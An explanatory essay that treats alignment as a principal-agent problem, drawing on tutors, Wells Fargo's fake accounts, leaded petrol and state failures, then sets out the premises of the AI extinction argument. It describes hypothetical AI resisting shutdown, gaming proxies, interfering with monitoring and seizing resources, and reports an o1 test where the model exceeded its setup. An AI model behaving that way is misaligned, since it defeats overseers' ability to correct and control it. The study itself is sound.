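# Alignment as a general problem of AI, people and societies, and why misaligned superintelligence is treated as an extinction risk

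## What is alignment, and what can be misaligned?

Alignment is the degree to which an agent's goals match the interests of the people it should serve. The word became common through research on artificial intelligence, where the "alignment problem" is the problem of building AI systems that do what people want. Misalignment is much older than computers, and occurs between employees and employers, managers and shareholders, and governments and citizens. Since the 1960s, a number of mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that it could become lethal in a machine far more intelligent than people. The argument is that a superintelligence whose goals leave out human beings might use up what people need to live while pursuing something else. Some researchers think this is likely and others think it is far-fetched. They disagree partly because they use the same words to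 mean different things.

### A tutor and a test

Suppose a mother hires a tutor to teach her daughter French. The tutor is an *agent*, meaning anything that chooses actions to bring about some results rather than others. The mother is the *principal*, the person or group on whose behalf an agent should act. An *objective* is the result that choices aim at. The mother's objective is for her daughter to speak and read French, but she cannot easily observe that, so she offers the tutor a bonus for every point the girl gains on a 200-word vocabulary test. The score is a *proxy objective*, a measurable or learned stand-in for what someone really wants.

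At first the proxy works, because children who know more French know more words, so score and skill rise together. But the tutor wants the bonus, tries several kinds of lesson, and keeps whichever kind raises the score fastest. The tutor is now an *optimiser*, a process that searches among possible actions for those that score highest on some objective. If an hour of conversation adds two points and an hour of drilling the 200 test words adds twenty, the tutor drops conversation. By spring the girl scores 195 but cannot ask the way to the station.

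Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target. For example, only some ways of raising scores on a French test also teach French. A limited search for ways to raise the scores will often settle on ordinary lessons, while a thorough one finds whatever raises them with the least effort, whether or not it teaches the language. Searching harder can therefore lead to less learning, even though the test has not changed.

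In the LessWrong essay *Alignment versus AI alignment*, the alignment researcher Alex Flint argues that optimising any fixed objective without limit usually leads to an outcome far from whatever the objective stood in for. Flint agreed with a commenter that some simple goals are exceptions. If the mother had wanted only a high score, for example, drilling would have served her perfectly. The problem arises when the proxy omits something a person values, which it nearly always does because human wants are complicated.

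A tutor can become more skilful without becoming better aligned. In the discussion under the essay, Flint and another commenter distinguished capability from alignment. Greater capability makes a system more likely to achieve some goal, while greater alignment makes it more likely that the goal it achieves is the one its operator intended. Some measures increase both, such as a company founder writing down a clear mission. Flint worries about systems with high capability and little alignment, since a weak system with bad aims achieves little.

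### Whose interests?

*What is AI Alignment?*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives a typical short definition: making sure that a system's goals and behaviour match what people actually want. The definition doesn't specify which people. Alignment is a relation with three parts: an agent, what it pursues, and whose interests count. We can't say whether a system is aligned until we specify whose interests count. If the mother mostly wants a certificate for a school application, the drilling tutor serves her well, but it serves a girl who hoped to talk to her grandmother in Marseille badly.

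Writers on AI differ on whom a system is to be aligned with. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on existential risk from AI, allows for alignment with a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The philosopher Travis LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that we cannot call a system aligned in the abstract, and that the useful question is whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and with what tradeoffs. One of LaCroix's examples is predictive policing, in which software uses past arrests to direct police. The software treats biased arrest records as a measure of actual crime, and the communities that bear the consequences have the least opportunity to correct the model.

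LaCroix also counts unequal information as a separate source of misalignment. A tutor who sincerely wants the girl to learn French may still teach her badly, and a mother who speaks no French will not notice. Delegation can fail this way without any mismatch of aims, but the argument about extinction depends mainly on aims. Unequal information matters to that argument because it can stop people from discovering a bad aim in time.

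"What people want" is also ambiguous in another way. An agent could follow its principal's instructions (raise the score), her intentions (teach French), or her interests, including interests she has not thought about. The difficulty grows with many principals. *The Compendium*, by Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour and three co-authors, makes a long public case for treating advanced AI as an extinction risk. It argues that working out "what we want" becomes vastly more complex as we move from one individual to all of humanity, because cultures and countries disagree about immigration, state intervention and morality itself. A commenter replied that nobody needs to settle all of this in advance. Developers could align an AI with a constitution that has procedures for resolving conflicts of value and for its own amendment, as states do. The reply has some force, though someone must still write the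 constitution. The disagreement matters less for extinction, since people who agree on little else mostly share an interest in staying alive.

### Employees, companies, governments and machines

The tutor in this story need not be a person. A language app whose developers trained it to raise test scores will drill the same 200 words. A tutoring company that advertises its pupils' average score has reason to do the same, as does an education ministry that funds schools by exam results. Each selects actions for the results they produce and should be serving somebody else, but can end up pursuing a stand-in for the goal it should have.

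Flint applies the same scheme to a market economy, a nation's courts, a company, a person's habits, a population of dogs and an AI system. In each case, someone chooses a workable statement of what they care about, then makes a lasting change to an intelligent system, hoping it will behave accordingly. The change might be property rights, a promotion policy, a breeding programme or a training procedure. Digging a ditch to bring water to a field does not qualify, because a stream is not an intelligent system. Cultivating a personal habit does qualify, and it can go wrong. Someone who cultivates hard work earns praise, then more responsibility, then more praise, and may end up working in ways that no longer serve the habit's original purpose.

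Some authors treat the human cases as central. According to *Alignment is social*, getting self-interested people to act for the good of others is the fundamental alignment challenge of human societies. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) argues that many companies and governments show little interest in following the will of humanity, and that democratic governments try to follow the will of their own voters but routinely struggle to carry it out. Economists study the basic situation as the principal-agent problem.

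In an answer to *Do alignment concerns extend to powerful non-AI agents?*, another LessWrong discussion, a commenter accepts that building institutions is an alignment problem but doubts that the arguments for worrying about AI carry over to them. The commenter attributes much of the difficulty with AI to how developers build it, which is by searching for behaviour that looks good in tests. The commenter adds that institutions tend to be weak when they go against interests their stakeholders share. That seems right, partly because an institution needs people to carry out its decisions, and those people can refuse.

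Flint points to a related difference. Countries and companies have often failed their founders' purposes, but none has ended life on Earth. Much of an organisation's intelligence comes from its members, so it cannot run much faster than the people trying to correct it, and a founder who sees the first results of a badly chosen goal usually has time to choose a better one. An AI system might move too quickly for that. The human cases are therefore good evidence that misalignment is ordinary, but we can infer little from them about how bad it could get in a system that is faster than its overseers and does not need their cooperation.

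### Where the idea came from

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in. Draughts programs of the day could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener's warning was partly about speed, because he thought people might in principle understand every part of such a machine but do so too late to matter.

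In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles, because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. In another, the sorcerer's apprentice sets a broom to carrying water and nearly drowns. In a third, a military machine learns its strategy from a war game whose rules for victory do not match what the country actually wants, and it wins on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it, they had better make certain beforehand that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire". The inability to interfere matters because a wrong purpose does limited damage when somebody can switch the machine off in time.

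Wiener doubted that people could simply demand obedience as well as intelligence. Slaveholders wanted slaves who were both intelligent and subservient, but he argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, but he did not explain how to make it docile.

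That gap became a research subject around 2000, when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began to write about "Friendly AI", meaning AI designed to be benevolent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a wide readership in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The field's current vocabulary comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, whom the reference article *AI alignment* credits with coining "value alignment problem". According to the article, some researchers were dissatisfied with the older phrase "control problem" because it can sound adversarial, as though the AI already had the wrong goals and engineers had to fight it.

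### Superintelligence, and AI at the end of 2026

Good's machine would now be called a *superintelligence*, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, including science and strategy. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a looser term that usually means an AI about as capable as people at cognitive work in general. Both terms describe only ability, and don't imply that the system is conscious, has feelings, or pursues any particular goal.

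At the end of 2026, the strongest AI systems outperform most specialists on some problems in mathematics and programming, but do worse than a competent professional on much open-ended work. No publicly known system is a superintelligence as defined above.

### Indifference, and kinds of bad outcome

*Indifference* means giving human survival and welfare no weight at all. *Hostility* means wanting people to suffer or die. The tutor who drops conversation has nothing against it, but teaching it earns no bonus. Most versions of the extinction argument concern indifference. Leahy and colleagues say explicitly that indifferent systems would threaten humanity without malice, by reshaping the world while people lacked the power to stop them.

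One commenter on *The Compendium* called the distinction between hostile and indifferent AI dishonest. Bank robbers want money and have no wish to hurt anyone, the commenter wrote, yet nobody would describe robbers who open fire as "non-hostile but misaligned". That is a fair point about blame, but the distinction still matters for prediction. A hostile agent would seek out survivors, while an indifferent one would harm people only where they, or the things they live on, were in its way or useful to it. Anyone who predicts extinction from indifference therefore has to explain why that would happen to everybody. Indifference is also a strong assumption. An AI that cared about people slightly, or in a distorted way, would be misaligned without being indifferent, and might behave quite differently.

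The possible outcomes also need separate terms. *Harm* covers any damage to people's interests, from a wasted year of French lessons to a war, and societies recover from most of it. *Disempowerment* is the permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its own future, whether or not people survive. It could come through a sudden seizure of power or a slow decline in human influence. *Extinction* is the death of every human being. *Existential catastrophe* covers extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Disempowerment usually counts as an existential catastrophe, though a future in which people lived well under the care of machines they could not overrule would be a disputed case.

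Authors often don't distinguish disempowerment from extinction. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describing what might follow if misaligned AI agents went uncorrected, writes that humans would be "sidelined, or dead". These two outcomes call for different evidence. In the discussion of *The Compendium*, one participant described a lawful and smooth, though rapid, transition in which people might end up like stray cats and dogs, alive but at the mercy of more powerful beings. Another advised arguing for disempowerment first, then giving separate reasons why a superintelligence might want to kill people. That is sound advice, because an AI able to take control of the world could still leave people alive. The distinction also matters for forecasts, since someone who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 10 per cent may put the chance of extinction much lower.

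## How does misalignment arise between people and in companies, markets and states?

The mother's trouble with her French tutor is an example of the *principal-agent problem*. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gives the standard account, which traces the problem to both sides looking after their own interests.

Such problems are common in everyday life. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) treats them as the general form of the alignment problem, with AI as a special case. A customer who orders groceries online wants fresh food, while the grocer wants to get rid of whatever is about to expire. A car owner wants only the necessary repairs, but the mechanic wants a bigger bill. An estate agent may prefer a quick sale to the best price. Voters choose a party for its platform, and the party drops it once in office.

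In all these cases the agent also knows something that the principal does not. The customer can't watch the grocer pick the tomatoes, a problem economists call *hidden action* or moral hazard. The voter can't tell beforehand what kind of politician is asking for support, a problem called *hidden information* or adverse selection. In other cases both sides know that the work was bad, but the principal can't prove it to a court. LaCroix cites a result by economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort that if the agent had no private information, the principal could write a contract that controlled the agent completely, even if their interests were opposed.

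That result assumes that somebody can enforce the contract. A shopkeeper who watches a robber empty the till has all the information she needs, but she can't stop him. Economists can usually take enforcement for granted between employers and employees, or shareholders and managers, but they could not if the agent were much more powerful than its principal.

Jensen and Meckling divide the cost of delegation into three parts. The first is monitoring, as when the mother pays a French speaker to sit in on lessons. The second is bonding, as when the tutor offers a refund if the girl fails an oral exam. The third is the *residual loss*, which is whatever the girl still fails to learn because the tutor's choices differ from the best ones. Eliminating the residual loss usually costs more than it saves, so a sensible principal tolerates some misalignment. Jensen and Meckling found the problem in universities,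 unions, cooperatives, government bureaus and the co-writing of their own paper. Tolerating some misalignment is reasonable in those places because the loss is limited and people can recover from it.

### Contracts with gaps

Nobody writes a contract that fully solves this problem. It would have to fix the agent's reward for every action in every possible circumstance, so that the agent had no reason to do anything the principal disliked. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why real contracts fall short of this. People can't foresee every circumstance, and it is expensive to think through and draft terms for those they can. Courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to know more later or trust a judge to fill it. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas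 next Tuesday for $200 has no term covering a hurricane that destroys the crop.

Designers of AI systems face much the same obstacles. In reinforcement learning, they write a *reward function*, a rule that scores what the system does in each situation, and the system learns to score highly. Designers overlook situations, run out of time, or don't know how to turn what they care about into a score. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that badly specified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

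Most human contracts work tolerably well despite their gaps. Suppose a worker who is paid for each box she moves finds a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around this one. If she broke it, she could expect a deduction from her pay, a worse reputation, and probably some shame. Law and custom have in effect added a term to her contract. A robot rewarded for moving boxes and not penalized for breakage would run straight into the vase. A rule against breaking things would not be enough either, since the boxes might hold medical supplies that injured people need at once, and even then the vase might be sacred to those people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that any robust solution will need AI that can consult human norms as it acts, much as the worker does.

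Language models trained on an enormous amount of human writing can now easily work out that the owner would want the vase left whole. But the worker also has reasons to follow that norm, and training on text gives a system knowledge of a norm much more reliably than a motive to follow it.

### Paying for half of a job

Some gaps remain because nobody can measure what should fill them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what this implies for pay. One of their examples was a dispute over whether to pay American teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity and clear writing in favour of the narrow skills tested. One teacher in South Carolina had already gone further and was caught in 1989 giving test answers to her geography classes.

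The French tutor fits their model well. Each week the tutor spends *e₁* hours on vocabulary drills and *e₂* hours on conversation. The tutor likes to work ten hours a week, and working more or less than that has a personal cost of ½(*e₁* + *e₂* − 10)², in the same units as pay. The mother's benefit is √(*e₁* × *e₂*), so neither activity is worth anything to her without the other. She can measure the drilling through the test and pay a bonus of *b* for each hour of it, but she can't measure the conversation.

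With *b* = 0, the tutor works ten hours and doesn't mind how they are split between drilling and conversation. The mother asks for five hours of each, which is worth √25 = 5 to her. With *b* = 2, an hour of drilling earns 2 and an hour of conversation earns nothing. Both are equally tiring, so the tutor stops conversing altogether and adds hours of drilling until the strain of another hour offsets the 2 it earns. That happens when *e₁* − 10 = 2, or at twelve hours.

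| Hours of drilling and conversation | Bonus at *b* = 2 | Tutor's personal cost | Tutor's gain | Value to the mother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 and 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 12 and 0 | 24 | 2 | 22 | 0 |
| 13 and 0 | 26 | 4.5 | 21.5 | 0 |

The mother pays 24 in bonuses for nothing. A smaller bonus would hardly help, because even with *b* = 0.01 the tutor would do 10.01 hours of drilling and no conversation. The fixed wage is close to the best possible arrangement. If the mother could measure both activities and paid ½ for an hour of either, the tutor would be willing to do 5.25 hours of each. The value would rise to 5.25 and the tutor's cost to 0.125, so the joint gain over the fixed wage would be only 0.125.

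Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the general version. In their model, when the unmeasurable work is essential and the two kinds of work compete fully for the agent's time, the best contract has no bonus, even for an agent who doesn't mind risk. When they compete only partly, the best bonus depends on *B₁* − *B₂*(*C₁₂*/*C₂₂*). *B₁* is the value to the principal of a little more measurable work, *B₂* is the value of a little more unmeasurable work, and *C₁₂*/*C₂₂* is the rate at which measurable work crowds out unmeasurable work. If drilling made conversation easier, the ratio would be negative and a bonus would help. In the tutor's case the ratio is 1 and, at five hours each, *B₁* equals *B₂*, so the best bonus is zero.

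They also point to evidence from business. Studies of electronics firms found that the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own salespeople or used independent ones. Fast-food franchisees, who own their restaurants, keep at least 90 per cent of sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. We would expect this if companies fear that a bonus would lead managers to neglect things that are hard to measure, such as the restaurant's long-term value.

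The fixed wage succeeds only because the tutor will work without a bonus and is happy to divide the hours as the mother asks. A tutor who hated conversation would avoid it even on a fixed wage. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that, for AI too, what looks like one task is really several. Fetching coffee, for example, includes not hurting anybody on the way. Designers may do better to reward the easily scored part weakly, or not at all, than to perfect that reward while the other parts have none.

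### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, gave its branch staff incentives much like the tutor's. The bank admitted the following facts in a 2020 settlement with the Department of Justice, the *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*. From 1998 it relied increasingly on "cross-selling", or selling more products to existing customers. It told investors that it sold people what they needed, but the figure it published was the number of accounts and products per household. Sales targets for branch staff rose nearly every year until 2013, and by about 2010 people in various parts of the bank thought the targets were far too high to meet with products that customers wanted.

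Thousands of employees met the bank's sales targets dishonestly. They forged signatures, invented PINs to activate debit cards, and moved customers' money into new accounts to make them count as funded. Some also changed customers' phone numbers and email addresses so that the customers would not find out and would not receive the bank's satisfaction surveys. These employees blocked the surveys only because honest answers could have got them fired.

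Wells Fargo counted 1,534,280 deposit accounts from May 2011 to July 2015 that customers may not have authorised, according to an order by the federal consumer-finance regulator (CFPB, 2016). About 85,000 of them, under 6 per cent, incurred fees, which totalled roughly $2 million. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Fines Wells Fargo $100 Million* also reports about 565,000 credit card applications that customers may not have authorised. The bank fired 5,300 employees, according to NAFCU's *Wells Fargo to pay $185M; 5,300 fired* (2016), and paid $185 million in penalties that year and $3 billion in 2020. The fraud raised the published figure but cost shareholders far more than it earned them.

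Responsibility extended beyond the branch staff. The bank dismissed a group of employees in Colorado for gaming sales in 2002. An internal investigator wrote of a "growing plague" in 2004, and by 2012 regional executives were regularly complaining that the targets were too high. The executive in charge of retail banking refused to change the sales model fundamentally. In an email that October, a colleague explained that this executive was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric". Investors watched the metric, and it affected the executive's own pay. In 2015 federal bank examiners received information that played the problem down.

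In Holmstrom and Milgrom's basic model, the agent merely neglects what nobody measures. Staff at Wells Fargo falsified the measurements and interfered with the checks on them. Their superiors had their own reasons not to look closely.

### Are companies agents in their own right?

The roboticist Benjamin Kuipers thinks that large corporations, like individual people, are agents. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), he uses a standard AI textbook's definition of an agent as something that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. A corporation has goals, makes plans, and keeps knowledge in its files and in the heads of its staff. It can outlive all its members and overrule the most powerful of them, as Apple did when it forced out its co-founder Steve Jobs in 1985. Kuipers thinks corporations lack consciousness and so cannot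 feel guilt or shame.

Jensen and Meckling reject this way of speaking. They describe a firm as a legal fiction at the centre of many contracts, and its behaviour as the outcome of a struggle among people who want different things. They argue that ascribing intentions to a company is as mistaken as ascribing them to the wheat market, which nobody does. Kuipers concedes that the removal of Jobs could be described as a political fight among senior managers, but sees that fight as the way a corporation makes a decision. Both descriptions fit the example, so it can't settle whether companies have intentions.

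A better test is whether an organisation keeps pursuing the same thing when its people change or object. Wells Fargo's sales model lasted through fourteen years of internal warnings, which supports Kuipers's view. But the admitted facts also show that pressures on particular people kept the model going, and it ended when regulators changed those pressures. It seems fair to call a corporation an agent in the broad sense, since its actions tend towards certain results, but it is a loosely organised one because it includes employees who work against its official goals or leak them to a newspaper.

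Kuipers also argues that because corporations compete and those that run out of money disappear, "Darwinian evolution" leaves the ones that concentrate on gaining and protecting wealth. On this account, founders could start with all sorts of purposes, and after a few decades of bankruptcies and takeovers the surviving corporations would behave as if profit were their supreme goal, even if nobody had chosen it.

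This is clearly right in part, but competition removes only firms that do worse than their rivals, and the rivals may have the same faults. Jensen and Meckling show that a manager who owns only part of a firm will run it less profitably than a sole owner would, because other people bear most of the cost of the manager's comforts. The result holds in competitive markets as well as monopolies. If every large firm has hired managers, competition won't remove the waste. People can also change the rules under which firms compete. Kuipers points out that the law allows directors to consider employees, customers and the environment if they can connect this to shareholders' long-term interests, and thinks that responsible firms might eventually do better than short-sighted ones. So competition pushes firms towards profit but doesn't force them to maximize it, and what is profitable depends a good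 deal on the law.

### Markets and leaded petrol

According to the first welfare theorem in economics, if people can trade everything they value and no one has market power or private information, self-interested trade leads to a point where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call this a form of alignment. They add that the outcome weights each person's wishes according to what that person owned at the start, so a market can meet all these conditions and still do little for the poor. Real markets don't meet them, and one of the most common failures is that a deal harms people who had no part in it.

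Leaded petrol harmed such outsiders. In 1921 researchers at General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and oil companies were soon selling it across the United States. They knew it was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died at a plant in New Jersey that made the additive. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General nevertheless reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban, though it asked for further study, and sales continued for decades. The US government began reducing the lead in petrol in the 1970s. National health surveys found that the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 78 per cent, from 12.8 to 2.8 micrograms per decilitre, between the late 1970s and about 1990, largely because of that change. The United Nations Environment Programme announced in August 2021 that Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for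 cars, had stopped. It estimated that the worldwide phase-out prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

Wells Fargo's fraud eventually hurt the bank's owners, but leaded petrol was profitable. Chemists, managers and shareholders mostly got what they wanted from one another. The misalignment was between the firms and everyone who breathed the exhaust, so better contracts inside the companies would have made no difference. If a single refiner had given up lead, its fuel would have cost more to make at the same quality, and the public would have breathed almost as much lead as before. Governments could remove that disadvantage by banning lead for all refiners at once, but it took about a century for this to happen everywhere.

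In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of criticism to the whole economy. They belong to the "post-growth" school, which opposes pursuing economic growth as a goal in rich countries. Humanity has crossed seven of nine "planetary boundaries", which are estimated limits to safe environmental change, while billions of people cannot meet their essential needs. From this they infer that an economy devoted to growth is not aligned with human wellbeing, and that AI built within it is unlikely to be aligned either. Their remedies include capping resource use and aiming for enough where firms and governments now aim for as much as possible.

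The diagnosis is open to dispute, since economic growth has also come with large falls in extreme poverty and child mortality. Extending it to AI is weaker still. O'Neill and colleagues write that developers in a growth economy "would be training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal". But a company that wants to grow usually trains its products to write code or answer questions, not to pursue growth, and it can have commercial reasons to make them obedient. A more modest version of the argument holds up better. Companies racing for profit have reasons to release systems early and cut testing short, and the harm from a mistake may fall mainly on outsiders, as it did with lead.

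### States

Governments can correct markets, but they are also agents, with voters as their principals. Officials know more than voters about what they are doing, and voters can punish them only every few years. Voters also want different things, and, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note, the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that no coherent measure of social welfare can come from individual preferences alone. Somebody has to judge which values count for more, and any judgement will leave the state misaligned with some of its citizens.

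The worst cases come from states that have silenced their critics. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials under pressure to meet grain targets reported harvests far larger than the real ones. The central government took grain based on these reports, which left peasants without enough to eat. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao Zedong dismissed him and the campaign intensified. Estimates of the death toll range from about 15 to 45 million. The local officials were gaming a target, much as tellers at Wells Fargo later did, but no court, newspaper or rival party in China could step in.

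### What has kept institutions in check

Institutions do great harm, but several things have usually limited it. They need people's cooperation, which a bank's tellers and depositors or an army's soldiers can withdraw. The law also limits companies, because courts can seize their money and premises. Firms with bad reputations lose customers to rivals. Employees who object create evidence even when they fail to change policy, and much of the Justice Department's case against Wells Fargo came from worried employees' emails.

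It has also helped that the damage built up gradually. Wells Fargo's staff gamed sales for some fourteen years and leaded petrol was sold for about a hundred. Oversight worked poorly in both cases, but people were still there to stop the damage.

These limits vary in strength. Competition constrains a monopolist less than a grocer, and courts constrain a dictator less than other rulers. Organisations would also depend less on staff and customers if machines could take over the work those people do, even if the machines did exactly what their owners told them.

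### How far the comparison with superintelligence goes

These causes of misalignment largely apply to AI too. An AI developer, like an employer, can't list everything that matters and tends to reward whatever is easy to score. An AI system with a poor objective could have an incentive to interfere with monitoring, like the one that led Wells Fargo tellers to change customers' phone numbers. Developers also work for several principals at once, including users, investors and the public, whose interests conflict, as the interests of motorists, refiners and children did.

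But a human agent already has interests of their own, while an AI system gets any goals it has from its design and training. LaCroix concludes from this that people and machines have no inherent conflict. In principle, developers could build an agent whose only goal was to serve its principal well, which no employer can do with an employee. They could also mistakenly build one with goals that no human has ever had.

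This second possibility removes a protection that people rarely notice, which is that the goals of human institutions nearly always include somebody's survival, however badly those institutions go wrong. The executives who sold leaded petrol had children who breathed the same air, and even a corrupt official needs food, a tolerable climate and other people. An AI would have an interest in human survival only if its makers had managed to give it one, or if it needed people for something else.

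The usual remedies may not carry over to AI either. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2025) imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. A human employee would assume that this ruled out fraud, and would fear dismissal or prison. Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on AI agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret. Kolt is discussing commercial agents of the near future. The difficulty would be greater with a superintelligence, because a fine or a prison sentence deters only an agent that cares about it and can't escape it.

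However, developers have powers over an AI system that no employer has over an employee. They can copy it, test it with thousands of staged temptations, examine its internal workings, retrain it or delete it. If Wells Fargo had been able to test each teller this way, it might have caught the fraud in the first month. These powers could make AI easier to align than any human institution, provided that the tests show how the system would behave outside them and that the system cannot stop developers from correcting it.

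Human history suggests that how much harm an agent does depends more on the limits it faces than on its motives. Tellers at Wells Fargo and grain officials in China responded to their targets in much the same way, but the tellers' customers lost money, whereas peasants in China starved.

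## What premises does the extinction argument need?

Wells Fargo's tellers chased a bad target, but people could eventually stop them. The extinction argument concerns an agent with a bad target that nobody can stop. Authors divide it up in different ways, but it comes down to six premises:

1. Somebody builds a superintelligence.
2. It pursues goals persistently, finding another way whenever something blocks it.
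3. Those goals give people too little weight.
4. Pursuing them calls for resources and for freedom from human interference.
5. The superintelligence can overpower humanity.
6. Nobody survives what it does next.

The goals in this chain are *final goals*, which an agent values for their own sake. Acquiring resources is usually an *instrumental goal*, which an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal.

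An AI could give human survival some weight and still give it "too little weight". Suppose that leaving people alive means giving up a trillion units of whatever else the AI wants. It would spare them if it valued their survival as much as two trillion units, but not if it valued their survival as much as half a trillion. How much weight is enough therefore depends on how much the AI must give up to spare people.

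### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known illustration comes from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It places no value on people. It gathers iron and electricity because they let it make more paperclips, and it resists being switched off or having its goal changed because either would mean fewer. It wins because it is far more capable than its opponents. In Bostrom's telling, it turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. People die because the factories take up everything they lived on.

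Bostrom used this example to show that an artificial mind need not share human motives, however intelligent it is, not to predict that anyone would build such a machine. He later gave the name *orthogonality thesis* to the general claim that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. In the 2003 essay, he recommends building superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, because it could protect humanity from other dangers.

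According to LessWrong's wiki article *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, Yudkowsky meant the paperclip story as a warning about training that produces the wrong goal. Developers try to give an AI a sensible goal, but it comes out of training wanting something that looks arbitrary to people, such as tiny molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips. Many readers instead take the story as a warning about careless instructions, in which a factory owner asks for paperclips and gets far too many. A more carefully worded request might save the factory owner, but it would not help Yudkowsky's developers, because their AI never acquired the goal they asked for. In both versions, the AI ends up with a goal that leaves people out, and the rest of the extinction argument is the same.

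### The argument from MIRI

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares is its president. MIRI's *The Problem* sets out the argument at length. It says that AI will surpass human ability because computers are faster than brains and much easier to expand. It also says that a superintelligence will pursue goals persistently, because nobody can finish long, difficult tasks in an unpredictable world without persistence. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program that changes its plan when its opponent blocks it but keeps trying to win.

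A superintelligence will probably have the wrong goals, because developers can shape an AI's behaviour but can't give it a particular goal or check that it has that goal. If its goals are wrong, it will seek control of resources and be able to take it. As a lower bound on its abilities, MIRI suggests a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times normal speed, which would let each of them do nearly two hundred years of thinking every week.

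MIRI gives several reasons why people would die. The AI could put their air, water, food and sunlight to other uses. It could kill them to stop them from interfering or building a rival superintelligence. Even if it didn't regard people as a threat, it might build machinery so quickly that the waste and heat made the Earth uninhabitable within months. MIRI concludes that governments should halt progress towards superintelligence worldwide.

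Yudkowsky and Soares make much the same case for general readers in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (Hiscott, 2025) describes how they compare training with evolution. Evolution favoured ancestors who liked sweet things because sugar supplied energy, but their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies no energy. An AI trained to win people's approval might likewise come to want something that has little to do with their welfare.

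The book's evidence of persistence includes a test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems. The programmers had forgotten to start one of the servers. The model found an open port, started the server itself and finished the task.

Yudkowsky and Soares think they can predict that a superintelligence would defeat humanity without knowing how, just as we can predict that Stockfish will beat a human player without knowing which moves it will make.

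The extinction argument doesn't require the AI to be malicious. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the AI to people who clear the forests where orangutans live because they want the land, although most of them would be glad for orangutans to thrive. The argument doesn't require the AI to be conscious either. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, call it a common misconception that only a conscious AI could be a threat. An AI can plan, deceive and compete for resources whether or not it is conscious, just as the chess engine Stockfish can win games without enjoying them.

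### Carlsmith's and Bensinger's versions

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that there is a risk of humanity permanently losing power to AI, rather than of extinction specifically. He gives six premises with a deadline of 2070, and assigns each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true. The first is that it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. The second is that there will be strong incentives to build and use them. The third is that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use. The fourth is that some systems in use will seek power on a large scale, causing perhaps a trillion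 dollars of damage. The fifth is that this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and the sixth is that this loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's six premises could all be true without anybody dying. He discusses extinction as one way an AI might disempower people, but an AI might also rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. He also doesn't assume that AI abilities will jump suddenly or that one system will dominate the world.

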